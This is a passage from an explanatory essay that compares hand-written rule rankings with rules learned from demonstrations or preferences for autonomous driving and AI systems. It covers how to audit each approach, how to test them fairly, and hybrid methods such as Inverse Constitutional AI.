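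Written orderings can go wrong in emergencies too. Censi and colleagues consider a car that can't stop for an obstacle and would hit an oncoming vehicle if it swerved. They put avoiding collisions that are the car's fault ahead of avoiding those that someone else causes, so the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. This seems sensible here, but under a strict ranking the car would also accept a fatal collision caused by someone else to avoid a minor one of its own. A designer who had thought only about the first case might miss this problem.

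### An outsider's check

Suppose an investigator wants to know why the car crossed the line at the van, and whether it would do so again if a cyclist were coming. With a fully ranked rulebook, the investigator can find the highest-ranked rule on which the two options differed and see which option broke it more badly. If the car instead uses a neural network that scores states and actions, the investigator would have to test the network in many situations and may still miss important ones.

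But the investigator has to check the definitions as well as the ranking. In one test, Chang and colleagues required only the centre of the car, not the whole car, to stay on the correct side of the road. The ranking stayed the same, but 69 of the rulebook's choices changed and its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 79.0%.

A learned rule can also be readable. *A Framework for Learning Scoring Rules in Autonomous Driving Planning Systems* (2025) presents a method that learns rules from demonstrations of correct driving alone. Each rule pairs a condition with an expected action, such as stopping when approaching a stop sign. If the method learned to pass vans at half a metre, a reviewer could see the rule and reject it.

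### How to test the two directly

A fair test would use the same car, planner and list of measurements for both approaches. One group would write an ordering without seeing any recordings. Another would record people driving in a simulator and infer constraints from what they did. Both versions of the car would then drive through new situations, and people who didn't know which was which would pick the more reasonable drive.

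The judges' choices matter because scoring each car on how closely it matched the recordings would reward the learner for copying bad habits. To have an 80% chance of detecting a method that wins 55% of the time, researchers would need about 780 independent comparisons. They should report emergencies separately, because averaging them with ordinary trips could hide collisions with pedestrians.

Researchers could also test the cars in fog that none of the demonstrations covered, or announce a new rule halfway through and measure how long each car took to follow it. Outside reviewers could examine each system and predict what it would do next. The researchers should also count the hours that experts and demonstrators spent, since a learner with a thousand hours of driving might do better only because it had more help.

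### Writing some parts and learning others

Designers can combine the two approaches. Censi and colleagues suggest fixing the safety rules at the top of a rulebook and learning details below them, such as how much room local drivers leave around obstacles. They say this can't compromise safety, even if someone deliberately supplies bad data, which is true as long as the car predicts collisions correctly. If the learned clearance shrinks to 20 centimetres, the planned path still avoids the person unloading, but the car hits them if they step back unexpectedly.

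Chang and colleagues also kept the immediate dangers at the top and used people's preferences to order the other groups separately for each situation. This raised accuracy from 80.9% to 86.0%. However, they chose from 24 possible orders with an average of only 18 pairs per situation. If they scored each order on the same pairs they used to choose it, some of the improvement was probably luck. A car would also need to identify which situation it was in to use the right order.

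*Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025) describes a learner that infers from demonstrations which context each state belongs to. People write one ranking of objectives for each context, such as a motorway or a construction zone, and the learner makes a separate plan under each ranking. It then compares the plans with the demonstrations. If the demonstrator's action in a state matches only the plan for construction zones, the learner assigns that state to the construction context. If several contexts fit equally well, it picks the one that people have marked as most important.

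Even correct rankings can conflict where contexts meet. The ranking in one context might send a robot forwards and the ranking in the next send it back, so it never reaches its goal. Rustagi and colleagues check for such loops and replan in the less important contexts while leaving the others fixed. In three simulated tasks where the robot knew the context of every state, 83% to 95% of runs reached the goal without this step, and all of them did with it. When the learner had to infer the contexts from ten simulated demonstrations, the rates were 97%, 96% and 63%. In the third task, an automated taxi had the right ranking for every context but often failed to arrive because it had misidentified the context.

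Another option is to learn exceptions to written rules. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring a violation of a higher-priority rule if it is below a threshold learned from data. Going 10 centimetres over the centre line might then be ignored, but going a metre over would still count. This could correct the case in which all 14 people disagreed with the experts' rulebook. But someone should decide which rules may have exceptions, because a learned threshold is much more worrying for hitting pedestrians than for crossing the centre line.

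### Inferring principles in words

People could also approve inferred rules before a system uses them. This is easiest if the rules are in ordinary language. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) starts with pairs of texts and a record of which one people preferred, and looks for a short list of principles that would explain their choices:

$$\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\,p_M(c)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |c|\le n .$$

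Here $c$ is the list, $n$ is the largest number of principles allowed, $p_o$ is the set of original preferences, and $p_M(c)$ is the set of preferences a language model produces when it follows the list. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which $p_o$ and $p_M(c)$ match.

A language model first proposes principles that could explain the choices. The method then groups similar proposals, keeps one from each group, tests how well each principle explains the preferences, and removes those that explain them poorly. If people usually picked the longer answer, the list might include "prefer longer answers", and a reviewer could decide whether this was a real priority or a bias to remove.

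Unlike inverse constraint learning, the method uses stated preferences and returns a list of principles instead of limits that a planner must obey. High agreement doesn't show that people had those principles in mind, since different lists may predict the same choices. A reviewer can strike out a bad principle, but can't tell from the list whether a principle is missing because the situation it covers never came up in the data.
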